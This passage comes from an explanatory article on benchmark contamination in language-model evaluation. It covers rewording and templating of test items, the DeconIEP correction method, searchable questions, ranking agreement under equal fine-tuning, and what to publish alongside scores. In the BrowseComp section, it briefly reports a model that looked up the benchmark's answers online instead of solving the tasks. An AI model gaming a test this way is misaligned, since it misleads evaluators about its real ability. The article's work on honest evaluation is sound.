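The older model's fall suggests that the later problems are harder by about six points. If the extra difficulty affects both models equally, exposure accounts for the other nine points of the newer model's fall. But harder problems often lower the scores of strong and weak models by different amounts. The estimate would also have a margin of error of up to about 19 points with 100 problems in each period, twice the effect itself. With 1,000 problems in each period, the margin would be about six points.

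A recently published problem isn't necessarily new. Someone who writes a programming exercise in 2026 may unknowingly repeat one from 2015 that a model may have learned. Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates for most of their CodeForces problems, which suggests that this could be common. They also point out that training collections have grown by a factor of thousands since 2020, so they expect these collections to include more test items unless filtering keeps pace.

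Replacing questions regularly has other drawbacks. A score from March and one from September come from different questions, so a fair comparison requires running the older model again, which may be impossible if its developer no longer offers it. Users have also had less time to find mistakes in the new answer keys. A benchmark that replaces all its questions twice a year may never get the scrutiny that eventually exposed the faults in MMLU.

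### New numbers and new wording

Altered items keep the task but change details such as the numbers. The pencil problem can become a template, "A shop has *a* boxes of *b* pencils", with the answer key *a* × *b*. A program can fill in new numbers for every test, and a model that has only memorized the answer "1,200" will get the question wrong.

The numbers need to be chosen carefully, because 4,837 boxes of 2,591 pencils would make a harder question, and a fall in accuracy could reflect the longer multiplication. An error in a template's formula can also spoil every version of a question, rather than the single item affected by an error in an ordinary answer key. Many questions, such as those about law or history, have no numbers to change.

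Rewording works for more subjects, but it can miss a great deal of contamination. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, fine-tuned models on general instructions mixed with a small number of benchmark questions, each repeated three times. For comparison, they trained clean versions on the same amount of data without the benchmark questions. They used MMLU and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The results for Llama 3 8B were:

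| Test questions | TruthfulQA: clean → contaminated | MMLU: clean → contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| The leaked questions | 47.4% → 98.6% | 57.6% → 92.1% |
| Paraphrases of them | 46.7% → 98.1% | 56.5% → 90.1% |
| Other questions from the same benchmark | 45.2% → 92.8% | 54.9% → 66.9% |

The leak of TruthfulQA questions raised the contaminated model's score by 51 points, but an auditor who reworded those questions would see the score fall by only half a point. The model also did far better on TruthfulQA questions it had never seen, perhaps because it had learned what the benchmark's correct answers tend to look like.

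Schaeffer and colleagues, by contrast, found that small contaminated models failed on reworded mathematics problems. Their models had to write out a solution, while the models described above only had to pick an option, and rewording a question leaves the correct option the same. A large fall in score on altered questions is therefore good evidence that a model relied on memory, provided the new versions are no harder. The absence of a fall is much weaker evidence that it did not.

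### Correcting the model's behaviour during the test

Chai and colleagues also propose a way to go on using a leaked benchmark. Their method, DeconIEP, leaves the questions alone and slightly disturbs how the model reads them, in the hope of weakening its memory more than its reasoning. It works in four steps:

1. Choose a reference model that has probably seen less of the benchmark, such as the version from before fine-tuning.
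2. Train a small network to produce a disturbance for each question. The training rewards disturbances that bring the suspect model's answers closer to the reference model's. It uses 400 benchmark questions that are not in the test.
3. Convert each test question into its embedding, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents text, and add the disturbance.
4. Run the suspect model on the result and mark its answers as usual.

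If e(x) is the embedding of question x and δ(x) the disturbance, the model f receives

e(x) + δ(x), with every number in δ(x) between −ζ and ζ

The researchers set ζ to 0.001 in their main tests. The next table gives accuracy on the leaked questions, and includes an older method that has another model rewrite each question before the test:

| Model and benchmark | Clean model | Contaminated model | With rewriting | With DeconIEP |
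|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 97.6% | 97.6% | 53.3% |
| Mistral, MMLU | 45.1% | 89.2% | 88.6% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5, TruthfulQA | 55.5% | 97.6% | 97.6% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5, MMLU | 67.0% | 90.5% | 89.8% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 47.4% | 98.6% | 94.3% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3, MMLU | 57.6% | 92.1% | 88.6% | 74.1% |

Rewriting barely helped. DeconIEP removed about three quarters of the inflation on average, but the remaining error ranged from less than one point to almost 25. It also lowered scores by one to four points on a benchmark that had not leaked.

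A stronger disturbance removes more inflation but also takes more points off scores that were not inflated. With ζ at 0.003, Llama 3's leftover inflation on MMLU fell from 16.5 points to 3.4, while the loss on the unleaked benchmark rose from 4.1 points to 7.0. The researchers could measure this because they had trained a clean model for comparison. Auditors in practice have no clean model, so they can't tell which setting gives the right score.

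The method may also erase real learning, because it pulls the model towards an earlier version of itself. If fine-tuning made a model better at chemistry, DeconIEP might count the improvement as contamination. The tests on an unleaked benchmark don't rule this out, since the fine-tuning was not meant to improve the skills that benchmark measures. DeconIEP also needs access to a model's internal numbers, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial systems. It is better suited to estimating roughly how much a leak matters in an open model than to producing a score for a leaderboard.

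### Questions that a model can look up

A model with web access can find an answer that was never in its training data. Humanity's Last Exam tested for this by running models with and without search tools and flagging every question that a model answered correctly only with search. People then checked the flagged questions and removed those whose answers were easy to find on the web. Questions from a reserve pool replaced some of them, and the set was fixed at 2,500 questions in April 2025.

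This check depended on the search tools of the time, versions of GPT-4o and Perplexity's Sonar. Newer systems can read many more pages before answering, so they can probably look up the answers to some of the remaining questions. The check may also have kept faulty questions. If a key contradicts the published research, a model that searches well will find a different answer, and the question won't be flagged. This could have contributed to the conflicts with the literature that FutureHouse later found.

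Removing searchable questions makes no sense for a benchmark such as BrowseComp, which tests whether models can find obscure facts on the web. Anthropic reported in 2026 that a model taking BrowseComp had found answers to the benchmark online instead of working them out from other sources. Testers can block pages known to contain the questions and read the record of each search, but they can't block copies they don't know about.

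### Rankings and equal preparation

Because so many things can distort a score, it may be safer to trust the ranking of models than their scores. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems (profiled in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, 2026), argues for this in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, drawing on the history of image recognition. Models that did well on the ImageNet benchmark usually did well on other sets of images. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot to differ from ImageNet as much as possible in everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the ranking was the same, but accuracy figures did not carry over even between similar datasets.

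The FrontierMath revision fits this pattern, since it raised one model's score by 32 points and left the rankings similar. But Hardt thinks rankings of language models are less dependable than those of image models. The image models had all learned from the same training set, while each language model has its own, so a weaker model may rank higher because it had more practice at the tasks in the test.

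Combining tasks by averaging models' ranks adds another problem, because a new model can change the order of the existing ones. Suppose model A ranks first on task 1 and second on task 2, and model B does the reverse, so their average ranks are equal. If a weak model C joins and beats A but not B on task 2, A falls to third on that task and B takes the overall lead, although neither A nor B has changed.

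Hardt's remedy is to give every model the same preparation. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested 61 open models on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after fine-tuning each model on the benchmark's own training questions. They compared the rankings from each pair of benchmarks with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

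The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, two benchmarks on average ranked 76% of model pairs in the same order before the extra training and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

The researchers also ranked the models by how well they predicted documents from 2025, which were too new to be in any model's training data. This test needs no questions, answer keys or graders. The ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning for models trained only to predict text (τ = 0.78), but the agreement was much weaker for models also trained to follow instructions (τ = 0.51).

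Giving every model the same preparation removes the advantage of extra practice, but it does not make a model forget leaked test answers. It also measures what a model could do after more training, while someone choosing a chatbot wants to know what it can do now. Equal preparation can be difficult too, because many benchmarks no longer come with training questions and some companies don't let customers fine-tune their models. The study required 1,464 fine-tuned models.

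It is also unclear how far the result applies to leaderboards. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and much of the agreement may come from large models beating small ones. Such agreement is little evidence that fine-tuning would determine the order of two leading models a few points apart.

Even a dependable ranking shouldn't separate models whose scores are too close to distinguish. On the Humanity's Last Exam leaderboard, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose 95% intervals lie entirely above its own. Five models with scores from 44.3% to 46.5% therefore share second place. The intervals still don't account for errors in the answer key.

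### What to publish with a score

In November 2026, Ganhotra proposed the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would record how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests impose, what the benchmark's makers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard should show a score for that part as well as for the whole.

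Developers already disclose some of this in footnotes. OpenAI noted evidence of memorisation beside GPT-5.5's score on SWE-bench Pro, and Anthropic noted for Claude Opus 4.7 that its checks had flagged some of the test problems in three versions of SWE-bench. To judge how much a score may be inflated, readers also need the score without the flagged problems. Even then, a model might score lower on the remaining problems because they are harder. Whoever chooses which problems to exclude should do so without looking at which choice favours their own model.

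Answer keys need version numbers, because correcting a key can change a score more than a new model does. Epoch AI gave the original FrontierMath sets dated names and kept the old results online after the revision. The page for the new version lists the number of problems corrected and removed. Without such labels, someone could compare an old model's score on the faulty problems with a new model's score on the corrected ones and mistake the difference for progress.

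Checking a score also requires knowing how the answers were graded. Humanity's Last Exam names the exact model that grades them, o3-mini-2025-01-31, and publishes its prompt, since another grader might accept a different degree of rounding. Publishing the code and prompt is not quite enough when the grader is a commercial model, because its owner may withdraw it. If benchmark makers also keep the models' responses, others can grade them again with a different grader and see whether the scores change.

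The record should also state how many attempts a model had and what they cost. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 Erdős problems in the official run, with one attempt and a budget of $300 for each problem. After many more attempts, the total rose to five. Epoch AI reported both results but kept the official score at 3% because the extra attempts did not follow the benchmark's fixed rules. Budgets were larger, the setup varied and some problems got more attempts than others. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run.

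Ganhotra wants companies to follow the same rule for their private benchmarks. In its GPT-5.5 announcement, OpenAI reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no results for other companies' models and did not describe the tasks or how it had checked them. OpenAI could have kept the tasks secret and still published the results of a review, the grader's error rates and each model's score on each task, identified only by number.
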